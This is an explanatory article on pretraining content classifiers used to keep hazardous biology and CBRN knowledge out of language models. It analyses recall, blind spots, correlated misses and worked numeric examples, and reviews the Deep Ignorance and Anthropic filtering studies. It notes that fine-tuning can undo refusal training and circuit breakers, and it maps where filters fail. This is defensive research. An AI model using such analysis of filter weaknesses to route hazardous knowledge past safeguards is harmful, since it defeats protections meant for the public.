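# Systematic blind spots of pretraining content classifiers

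## How a pretraining filter works and what it misses

A pretraining content classifier is a program that scores the documents in a language model's training data by subject, so that the developer can remove text on a hazardous subject before training begins. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building one of these models. The developer gathers hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts each token well from the tokens before it. The model learns most of its factual knowledge during this stage. Shorter rounds of post-training then shape how it answers questions, follows instructions and refuses requests.

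A developer that does not want its model to know about biological weapons can act during pretraining or afterwards. Refusal training, the usual post-training method, teaches the model to decline requests, while unlearning methods try to erase a capability from a finished model. Both tend to leave more of the knowledge in place than they seem to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts and concludes that several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small collection of documents) are consistently enough to undo them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, adds that it can be hard to unlearn harmful content without damaging other abilities. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. These weaknesses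 make it appealing to act during pretraining instead. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in its own account of *Deep Ignorance* that a model that knows nothing about the subject is unlikely to help an attacker, even if it never refuses.

Filtering works better for some kinds of content than for others. Studies that removed toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can produce toxic text even after filtering because toxicity needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents. Their own results fit this conjecture, which also explains why a filter's errors matter, since the model trains on whatever part of that small subset the filter misses.

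### Recall, precision and threshold

The target domain, which several papers call the forget domain, is the knowledge that a developer wants to keep out of the model, and the retain domain is the knowledge that the model should have. The filter decides whether to keep or remove each document based only on that document's text, and it doesn't track what it has already let through. The kind of filter that takes the least compute is a blocklist, a list of words whose presence flags a document. A classifier takes more compute and gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Some recent work, such as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), filters single tokens instead of whole documents.

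A filter can go wrong in two directions. It can let a target-domain document through, which is a miss, or it can remove a document that belongs to the retain domain. Two ratios keep track of this:

- recall = target documents caught ÷ all target documents
- precision = target documents caught ÷ all documents removed

In this invented example, a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, and 1,000 of them are about veterinary medicine, the target domain. The same classifier might behave as follows at three thresholds.

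| Threshold | Target documents caught | Target documents missed | Other documents removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 5,100 | 90% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 980 | 20 | 48,020 | 98% | 2% |

At the lowest threshold, 49 of every 50 documents that the filter removes have nothing to do with animals. The developer may well accept this, because the filter removes less than 5% of the corpus. Precision is this low because only 1,000 of the million documents are about animals, so even a small error rate on the other 999,000 produces far more false positives than true positives. Accuracy is useless as a measure for the same reason, since a filter that removed nothing would classify 99.9% of the documents correctly.

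Rarity does not lower recall in this way, but recall is much harder to measure. Finding the last 20 misses would require searching the remaining 951,000 documents. Recall also does not show which documents were missed or whether they have anything in common.

### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

*Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, contains the fullest public description of such a filter. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford used a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a hazardous one. Their proxy was the biology in WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to be close to bioweapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. The makers of the benchmark also supply scientific papers from the target domain and 66,360 general biology papers.

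The first stage is a blocklist. The team gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, and had it extract scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in general text. In a second pass, the model kept only terms that were relevant to biological risk on their own. The team also required that target-domain papers account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences, which removed words common to all of biology. This left 6,178 terms. Many are names of virus groups or laboratory products, but others, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", are terms any biology student might write.

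The filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms without further checks, which covers 91.58% of the pretraining documents. Documents with two or more go to a classifier, which the team made by retraining ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to output a score. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, 67,517 of them from the target domain. The expert-labelled examples were all scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some of them as articles, lectures and exams, and added web documents labelled by Llama. All the training text was in English. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document.

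In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate how the filter works with three short texts. The example is simplified so that one listed word is enough to send a text to the classifier. The filter keeps a sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus because it contains no listed word. It also keeps advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens, which goes to the classifier but scores low. It removes a text that explains how to create a pathogen because that text scores high.

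The threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the documents in the smaller, more scientific collection that the models train on last, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. A classifier's scores have no fixed meaning outside that classifier, and developers choose the threshold by checking how much text it removes and how that affects the model.

Target-domain text can slip through at either stage. A document with only one listed term never reaches the classifier. If the blocklist catches a share *r*₁ of the target-domain text and the classifier catches a share *r*₂ of the target-domain text that reaches it, together they catch *r*₁ × *r*₂. With shares of 98% and 95%, for example, they catch about 93%. The classifier is meant to raise precision, but it can only lower recall, so the team's strong filter omits it and removes every document with two or more listed terms.

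On held-out test documents, O'Brien and colleagues measured 98% recall for the blocklist alone. Precision was 58% on the papers and their rewritten versions, and 44% once they added web documents. Roughly 36% of the documents in that larger test set belonged to the target domain, far more than one would expect on the web, so precision in real use must be lower. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If 1% of all pretraining documents belonged to the target domain, its precision could be at most 12%. Recall may also be lower in real use, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers used to build the blocklist, and the team did not measure recall on the training data.

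### What filtering did to the models

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were English web text, about 410 million documents, and the last 50 billion included a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer material. One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions, which were repeated slightly to reach the same number of tokens. The architecture and training settings were identical, so a difference in scores is good evidence of what the removed text contributed. Building and running the two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation of a training run.

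Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the full benchmark right with no knowledge of biology, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868 "robust" multiple-choice questions. They also ran a cloze version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Its choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

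The strong filter lowered the score on the robust questions from 42.97% to 35.37%, and the cloze score from 36.34% to 24.44%, which is chance level. The average over four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 56.05% to 55.53%. Using the more lenient two-stage filter throughout worked almost as well, with scores of 35.25% on the robust questions and 25.74% on cloze. Differences of about a point between individual models are weak evidence.

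The ten points above chance on the multiple-choice questions are harder to interpret. Part of that margin may be skill at taking tests, since the robust set excludes only the questions that all three other models guessed. Part may be real knowledge, which the model could have learned from documents the filter missed or from general biology the filter rightly kept. The scores can't separate these explanations, so they are only indirect evidence of what the filter missed.

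The team tested whether tampering could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of target-domain papers over 10,000 steps. EleutherAI reports that scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model. A model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, returned to its unprotected level after a small amount of the same fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke that safeguard, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. However, when the researchers put the relevant passage into the prompt, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

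### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues tried a similar intervention at Anthropic in August 2025, but targeted a broader category, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They scored every document in a pretraining corpus and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples, with one model in each pair trained on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data.

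The researchers first compared several classifiers. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a version of it without refusals answer hazardous ones. They then ranked the classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document scored highest, at 0.96, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

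At a threshold of 0.939, filtering with the small classifier lowered accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4). Chance is 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. No test of harmless ability showed a significant drop. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42% of the margin above chance on robust multiple choice and all of it on the cloze questions. These results don't allow a fair comparison of the two filters, because the models, the questions and the breadth of the target domain differ, and a model that starts at 33.7% has little accuracy above chance to lose.

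When Chen and colleagues added the top-ranked classifier as a second step after the small one, the filtered model unexpectedly scored slightly higher on CBRN than a model trained without filtering. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones on which they had graded the classifiers. The classifier's F1 of 0.96 on model-written answers was evidently a poor guide to its performance on web documents.

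### Which developers filter

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment and do not claim that Anthropic trains its released Claude models on data filtered this way. The plainest statement about a released model comes from OpenAI, which wrote in the August 2025 model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. According to a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also roughly halved several biology datasets. This is less precise than using a classifier because it removes harmless biology along with the hazardous material.

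OpenAI's wording for its other models is more general. In the GPT-5 system card, it refers to safety classifiers that help keep "harmful or sensitive content" out of the data. Its public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship, published under the EU's AI Act, mentions "safety filtering before training" for public datasets. Neither phrase names a scientific domain.

O'Brien and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic also mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025, but that no developer gave precise details of what it removed, its method, the amount removed or the measured results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what recall these filters reach, or for which kinds of text it drops. Developers seem to be disclosing less over time. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted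 the strategies for removing harmful text into eight kinds, several of them aimed at toxic language. They found that recent reports describe their filters only in very generic terms, and that some, including those for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mention no strategy for removing harmful text.

Developers of biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, are more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), for example, the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Subject filtering is also not universal among new language models. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, filtered for duplicates, personal data and sexual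 content, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves filters for particular harms to future work.

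## Random misses and systematic misses

A trained classifier gives the same document the same score every time, but its misses can still be treated as random. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make a similar point about software in *Modelling software design diversity*. A program that fails on one input will fail on it again until someone fixes the fault, but its failures still need a probabilistic description because nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive. For a filter, one useful source of probability is the training of the classifier. Suppose a developer trained it many times by the same method, each time on a fresh sample of labelled documents, and let *m*(*x*) be the share of these classifiers that would miss the target-domain document *x*.

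Misses are random if *m*(*x*) is the same for every target-domain document and a miss on one document does not change the odds of a miss on any other. The second condition is needed because misses can cluster even when *m*(*x*) is equal everywhere, as could happen if each training run left the classifier blind to a different animal species. A miss is systematic if a feature of the document makes the miss likely, so that the filter misses similar documents together. A slice is a set of documents that share a feature, such as a language, a format or a subfield. A blind spot is a slice on which the filter's miss rate is far above its average. Real filters produce both random and systematic misses.

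### Overall recall as an average over slices

Overall recall can hide a blind spot because it is a weighted average. Divide the target domain into slices that don't overlap. If slice *k* holds a share *w*ₖ of the target documents and the filter has recall *R*ₖ on that slice, then

*R* = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ

This is a count of the caught documents, slice by slice, divided by the total. Take the invented corpus with 1,000 documents about veterinary medicine, and suppose that 50 of them are about poultry. Two filters with very different misses can have the same overall recall:

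| Filter | Recall on 50 poultry documents | Recall on 950 others | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same miss rate everywhere | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Blind to poultry | 0% | 100% | 95% |

Each filter misses 50 documents. If the misses were random, two or three of them would be about poultry, and the chance of missing all 50 poultry documents would be 0.05⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁵. A developer who cares about the amount of text should weight the slices by tokens, since a slice of long textbooks can hold 5% of the documents but a much larger share of the words.

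High overall recall limits how low recall can be on a large slice. If overall recall is *R*, a slice holding a share *w* of the target domain has recall of at least 1 − (1 − *R*)/*w*. At 95% overall recall, a slice holding half of the domain has recall of at least 90%, and one holding a tenth has at least 50%. A slice holding a twentieth or less could have recall of zero.

Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases, which may affect how a model trains and performs. They re-examined a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Its sensitivity (recall) was 98.1% over 643 fractures. When a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, sensitivity was 91.1% on cervical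 fractures, an uncommon type, and 90.0% on subtle fractures. At those rates, cervical fractures were 13% of the cases but more than half of the misses. The subtle group had only 38 cases, about four of them missed, but the researchers found both differences statistically significant.

Checking recall on the groups a developer already records may not be enough. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the most readily available information about each image. Similarly, a filter could have equal recall on every website in a corpus and still miss the same subfield on all of them.

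### Random misses as label noise

Research on label noise makes the same distinction in other words. A noisy label is a recorded class that may differ from the true one, and a filter's decision to keep or remove a document is a label of this kind. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) credits Frénay and Verleysen with the detailed taxonomy. Its main types, where *y* is the true class and *ỹ* the recorded one, are:

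- symmetric noise, in which every label flips with the same fixed probability
- class-conditional noise, in which the probability depends only on the true class: Pr(*ỹ* = *q* | *y* = *p*) = *M*ₚ,q
- instance-dependent noise, in which it also depends on the example *x*: Pr(*ỹ* = *q* | *y* = *p*, *x*) = *M*ₚ,q(*x*)

Class-conditional noise is the special case in which *M*(*x*) is the same for every *x*. A filter makes class-conditional errors if it misses 5% of target documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others, regardless of their content, and its misses are then random. Systematic misses are instance-dependent noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) writes the probability that a positive example *x* receives a negative label as ρ₊(*x*), which corresponds to *m*(*x*) above. It also attributes class-dependent noise to "systematic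 confusion between classes", so "systematic" can mean nearly the opposite in this literature of what it means here.

The class-conditional assumption, that labelling errors depend only on the true class, fits real labels badly. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tests it on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs in 14 classes, many of them wrongly labelled. If the assumption held, nothing else in a photograph could help a network predict the errors, and even a perfect network would disagree with at least 38.17% of the recorded labels. The researchers trained a network on half of the photographs, and it disagreed with only 16.05% of the recorded labels in the other half, so it must have learned to predict many of the labelling mistakes from the images. They calculate that class-conditional noise would produce such a result with a probability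 below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This calculation treats the estimated error rates as exact, which they are not, but a gap of 22 percentage points is hard to explain by estimation error.

Repeating the labelling process also helps distinguish random errors from systematic ones. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports an experiment that corrupted a dataset's labels ten times and counted how often each item was mislabelled. Errors from class-dependent noise were not concentrated on particular items, while noise generated by a language model repeatedly affected the same ones. The equivalent test for a filter is to retrain the classifier several times and check whether it keeps missing the same documents.

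Experiments on filtering often simulate random errors because they are easy to produce. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford measured the effect of classifier error by flipping the classifier's decisions at random, although they describe their training labels as "noisy in systematic ways". Their best classifier already disagreed with those labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 10% of its decisions would raise the total error to 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 18.8%, of which 9.9 points are the classifier's own errors and 8.9 are random. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of adding random errors to any systematic ones already present.

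Chen, Ye and colleagues prove that under class-conditional noise the correctly labelled examples still cover the whole class, while under instance-dependent noise they may leave out part of it. When a filter's errors are systematic, a developer who studies only the documents the filter caught could therefore find no examples from a blind spot.

### Three meanings of "correlated"

People often describe systematic misses as correlated, but the word is ambiguous. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) noted in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that it appeared to mean different things to different authors. With filters, it can mean that misses are related to a surface feature of the text, to the facts in the text, or to another classifier's misses. Suppose a classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 veterinary documents, and 200 of the 1,000 are forum posts.

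Comparing the miss rates for documents with and without a surface feature shows whether misses are associated with it. Suppose a classifier should flag 1,000 documents, 200 of which are forum posts, and it misses 100. If 80 of the missed documents are forum posts, the classifier misses 40% of the posts and 2.5% of the other documents, so forum posts are a blind spot.

The same blind spot can concentrate misses on one fact and not on another, depending on which documents contain each fact. Suppose the normal body temperature of a horse appears in ten documents, two of them forum posts. The filter misses 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.025 = 1 of them on average, as many as with random misses. A trick for getting a cat to swallow a pill also appears in ten documents, but all ten are forum posts, so the filter misses four on average. If the classifier's misses are independent within each format, it misses any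 given pair of those posts with probability 0.4², or 16%, compared with 1% for random misses.

Misses can also cluster around a set of facts, even when the missed documents share no surface feature. A classifier whose training data included nothing about alpacas might miss papers, textbook chapters and forum posts about them. How many missed copies a model needs to learn a fact is a separate question.

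Whether two classifiers share misses depends on both of them. If a second classifier also misses 100 of the 1,000 documents, we would expect about 10 misses to overlap by chance. An overlap of 60 would show that the two share a weakness, even if nobody could identify the feature behind it. But the first classifier could have a severe blind spot for forum posts that the second does not share.

### Why classifiers err systematically

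Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected a model to do badly on a subset of cases if the subset is rare, its labels are less accurate, its distinguishing features are subtle, or some other feature usually accompanies the right answer. Their results suggest that rarity alone need not cause a blind spot. In a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, only 11% of the abnormal cases contained metal hardware, yet the model recognized these best. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three subtypes they examined. This disease is visually subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal.

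The most obvious cause of systematic misses in a filter is narrow training data. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained mostly on scientific papers may struggle with other kinds of text. Their training set also includes rewritten versions of the papers, which vary the style but keep the subject matter. Papers and rewrites made up 90% of the target-domain training documents and ordinary web pages made up the other 10%, so facts that none of the papers mention could have entered those documents only through the web pages.

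An unbalanced training set also encourages shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany the right answer but aren't the reason for it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a clear case in a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then measured how well the model separated pneumothorax from other images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The overall score of 0.87 hid the poor performance on untreated patients, who are in the most danger, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain.

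The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could have learned a similar shortcut from its training data. Target-domain documents made up 44% of the papers and rewrites but only 11% of the web pages, so a classifier could lower its training error by treating web style as evidence against the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues did not report a test for this, and their very low threshold would offset some of the effect. They did find signs of a shortcut that causes false positives. Their two-stage filter removed a Wikipedia page about a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant. The filter seems to have treated pandemic vocabulary as evidence of virology. A classifier that relies on such vocabulary is also more likely to miss virology that doesn't use it.

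Developers rarely have enough expert labels, so they often train the classifier on labels from a larger model, and it can end up with the same gaps as that model. Random mistakes in the labels do less harm, because no pattern connects them to the text. Chen, Ye and colleagues compared random mistakes with mistakes that depended on the content being labelled. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, with equal shares of wrong labels. The networks fitted the content-dependent mistakes more easily, and those mistakes lowered their best accuracy on correctly labelled test images more than random ones did. Rathi and Radford had a small, weak classifier label the training data for a larger one. The larger classifier was better than the smaller one at judging single tokens, but consistently worse at judging whole documents, which is what most pretraining filters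 do.

The components of a filter can also share a source. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist terms and most of the classifier's target-domain examples came from the same papers. Both components were also built with the help of Llama 3.3 70B, so a subject that Llama fails to recognize as relevant could get past several steps. Llama labelled only web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The classifier therefore never trained on a target-domain web page without blocklist terms.

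The same choice affected the measurement of recall. The blocklist caught 98.02% of the 9,782 target-domain papers and rewrites in the test set. When O'Brien and colleagues added 1,027 target-domain web pages, recall rose to 98.21%. All of those pages contained blocklist terms by construction, and counting all 1,027 as caught reproduces the new figure exactly, so they could not have revealed any of the blocklist's misses.

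### The arithmetic of combined classifiers

The effect of combining two classifiers depends on the removal rule. Some filters, such as the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*, remove a document only if both stages flag it. Recalls then multiply if misses are independent, so two classifiers that each miss 5% of the target documents together miss 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. They miss 5% if their misses are identical and 10% if their misses never overlap. Under this rule, a shared blind spot therefore lets through fewer target documents than two separate ones.

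If either of two classifiers can remove a document on its own, a document that should be removed gets through only when both miss it. If each classifier misses 10% of these documents and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If one shared blind spot accounts for all their misses, together they still miss 10%, the same as one classifier alone.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general case in a NASA report on redundant software, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. They let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible programs that fail on input *x*. It plays the same role as *m*(*x*) does for classifiers, and for two classifiers trained independently by the same method their result becomes

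Pr(both miss) = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The variance measures how much *m*(*x*) differs between documents. It is zero only if *m*(*x*) is the same for practically every document, so independent training does not by itself make misses independent. If *m* is 0.1 everywhere, 1% of documents get past both classifiers (0.01 + 0). If *m* is 1 on a tenth of the documents and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.09 and 10% get past both (0.01 + 0.09). According to Littlewood and colleagues, the assumption that separately written programs fail independently has proved untenable.

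Classifiers built by different methods can have different weaknesses. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. The table pairs four possible partners with the classifier that misses 40% of forum posts and 2.5% of other documents. Each partner also misses 10% of documents overall. Within each format, its misses are independent of the first classifier's, except in the third row.

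| Second classifier | Missed if either may remove | Missed if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of every format | 1% | 19% |
| Has the same weakness for forum posts | 3.25% | 16.75% |
| Misses exactly the same documents | 10% | 10% |
| Misses no forum posts and 12.5% of the rest | 0.25% | 19.75% |

The two percentages in each row add up to 20% because the share missed by both plus the share missed by at least one equals the sum of the individual miss rates. More overlap therefore raises the miss rate under one rule and lowers it under the other.

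Language models, which supply many of the labels for filters, share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. In one collection of questions, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on almost all of those they gave the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

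A filter can miss a document in only one way, so agreement on a particular wrong option has no equivalent there. The more relevant figure from the Colombian test is that all 15 models got 1.6% of the questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been only 0.003%, even if each model had been wrong half the time. These figures come from exam questions and do not carry over to document filters, but they show how far off a calculation that assumes independence can be.

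*Deep Ignorance* does not report how much the misses of its blocklist and its classifier overlap. The overlap is probably larger than chance would produce, because both came largely from the same papers. If so, the two-stage filter's recall is somewhat higher than the product of the two components' recall rates, and letting either component remove documents on its own would recover fewer of the misses than it would if they were independent.

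## When missed documents add up to a body of knowledge

A filter that catches 95% of the documents in a target domain can leave a model with almost none of the domain, with one complete subfield, or with nearly all of it. The outcome depends on how the missed documents are distributed over the facts they contain. The usual view is that systematic misses are more dangerous than random ones, and the argument for it has four premises:

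- A fact appears in many documents.
- A model needs several exposures to a fact (occurrences in its training text) to learn it.
- A useful capability needs many linked facts.
- Systematic misses fall on linked facts together.

If all four are true, random misses let through too few copies of each fact for the model to learn most of the facts, but a blind spot lets through every copy of a connected set of facts, so the model learns the whole set.

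### Testing the premises

Common facts appear in many documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. Questions in TriviaQA, a standard test, often had between 100 and 100,000 such documents. These counts are too high because they include documents that mention both names without connecting them. The researchers checked 300 pairs of questions and documents by hand and found that only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. At that rate, a count of 100 means about 33 documents that state the fact. Trivia questions also favour well-known subjects, so technical facts may be much rarer.

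The same study supports the premise that models need several exposures to learn a fact. Kandpal and colleagues grouped questions by how many relevant documents a web corpus contained, took 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell clearly on questions that many documents had covered but hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model did badly on those too. Estimates of how many exposures a model needs vary widely with the model and the training data.

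The evidence that useful capabilities need many linked facts is less direct. Diagnosing a sick horse, for example, takes many facts, while stating a horse's normal temperature takes only one. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect on a tiny scale, in which a model answers correctly only when it has learned every token the answer needs. As partial knowledge builds up, the model's accuracy stays flat and then rises suddenly. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), researchers trained models on an artificial language with exact rules and argued that tasks which improve at the same moment probably share a structure the model has just learned. These results make the premise plausible, but they don't show how many facts a real scientific task requires.

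Whether systematic misses fall on linked facts depends on the feature that causes them. A classifier that doesn't recognize the vocabulary specific to a subfield will miss the whole subfield. A single source can also carry many linked facts. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that an educational website contained a substantial part of the electrical engineering questions from MMLU, a well-known test, along with answers and explanations. The site was part of a public dataset used to train another model, OLMo 2. Nobody was trying to filter out electrical engineering, but a filter that misjudged that site would have let all of this material through. A blind spot for a language or a format may instead let through a small share of the documents on every fact.

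No experiment so far seems to have compared these cases directly. Rathi and Radford's test of classifier error, for instance, added only random mistakes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from a training corpus and used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. This second defence cannot use documents that the classifier missed, so it protects against them only if its effects generalize. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary which subdomains their classifier missed. They also warn that some of their test sets may share the classifier's blind spots, because it selected those sets too.

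### A worked example with 1,000 facts

Suppose veterinary medicine consists of 1,000 facts, in 20 subfields of 50 facts each. Each document states one fact and each fact appears in 100 documents, which makes 100,000 documents. A language model learns a fact if at least ten documents in its training data state it, and otherwise learns nothing about it. The filter misses 5% of the documents, or 5,000. All these numbers are invented.

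If the misses are random, the number of missed copies of a fact follows a binomial distribution with a mean of five. The chance that at least ten copies get through is

Pr(Binomial(100, 0.05) ≥ 10) ≈ 2.8%

The model therefore learns roughly 28 facts, an average of one or two per subfield. On average, it learns nothing in about five of the 20 subfields.

Now suppose the filter misses every document about poultry and catches everything else. Poultry has 50 facts with 100 documents each, so the filter again misses 5,000 documents. The model trains on each poultry fact 100 times and learns all 50.

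Finally, suppose that 5% of the documents on every fact are in Portuguese, and that the filter misses all of these and nothing else. The model sees each fact five times and learns none of them.

The results change if each fact appears in more documents, even though the filter's recall is still 95%:

| Documents per fact | Facts learned if misses are random | If the filter misses one subfield | If the filter misses one language |
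|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 545 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 996 | 50 | 1,000 |

With 400 documents per fact, random misses let through an average of 20 copies of each fact, and less than 1% of facts have fewer than ten. The missed subfield still contains only 50 facts, so the extra copies teach the model nothing new. The missed language supplies 20 copies of every fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models recall frequent facts more easily in each language it tested, so these copies should at least teach the facts in Portuguese. The model may or may not be able to use them in English.

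*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English training documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it. These short quotations added up to enough French for the model to learn from.

Counting facts understates the difference between 28 scattered facts and 50 linked ones. If a task needs two facts from the same subfield, the 50 poultry facts form 1,225 usable pairs, while the 28 scattered facts form only about 19. For tasks that need three facts, the numbers are 19,600 and about 9. With 400 documents per fact, the advantage reverses, and random misses leave the model with about 24,300 of the 24,500 possible same-subfield pairs.

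### How clustering changes what the model learns

These results follow from a more general rule about the spread of exposures. Suppose each fact appears in *n* documents, and let *m* be the filter's miss rate on the documents about a particular fact. If misses are independent once *m* is fixed, the number of exposures per fact has

- mean = *n* × (average of *m*)
- variance = *n* × (average of *m*) × (1 − average of *m*) + *n*(*n* − 1) × (variance of *m*)

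When a filter's misses cluster on certain facts, the mean number of missed documents per fact stays the same but the variance increases. With 100 documents per fact and a mean of five missed, the variance is 4.75 if the misses are random and 475 if the filter misses one whole subfield.

When the mean number of exposures per fact is far below the threshold a model needs to learn a fact, the model learns only the facts that get many more exposures than average. A wider spread creates more of these facts. When the mean is far above the threshold, the model learns nearly everything, but a wider spread pushes some facts below the threshold. In the missed language, the spread is zero because every fact gets the same number of exposures, so the model learns all of them if the mean reaches the threshold and none otherwise.

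The rule is less reliable near the threshold or when the clustering is extreme. A model needs at least ten of the 5,000 missed documents for each fact it learns, so it can learn at most 500 facts from them. A filter that misses all of poultry lets through 100 copies of each fact, 90 more than the model needs. The model can learn far more from a partial blind spot. In the following table, the filter misses some documents in the affected subfields and none elsewhere, and its overall recall is always 95%.

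| Subfields affected | Miss rate in those subfields | Facts learned, 100 documents each | Facts learned, 400 documents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 28 | 996 |
| 10 | 10% | 274 | 500 |
| 5 | 20% | 249 | 250 |
| 2 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

With 100 documents per fact, a classifier that misses 20% of the documents in each of five subfields lets the model learn nearly all of those subfields. This is much worse than missing one subfield entirely, although 80% recall in a subfield looks less alarming than zero. Random misses become about as harmful as missing one whole subfield at 110 documents per fact, when the mean is only 5.5 exposures per fact.

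In a training experiment, as in the table, spreading a fixed number of exposures over more facts helped until there were too few for each fact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 1.28 million invented biographies into web text and trained 410-million-parameter models on the mixture. The models learned almost none of the biographies. The researchers then kept only a random quarter of the people and repeated their biographies more often, so that biographies filled the same share of the training text. Accuracy rose to 24%. Keeping half raised it to 37%, and keeping 56% raised it to 40%. At 62.5%, accuracy dropped back to almost zero.

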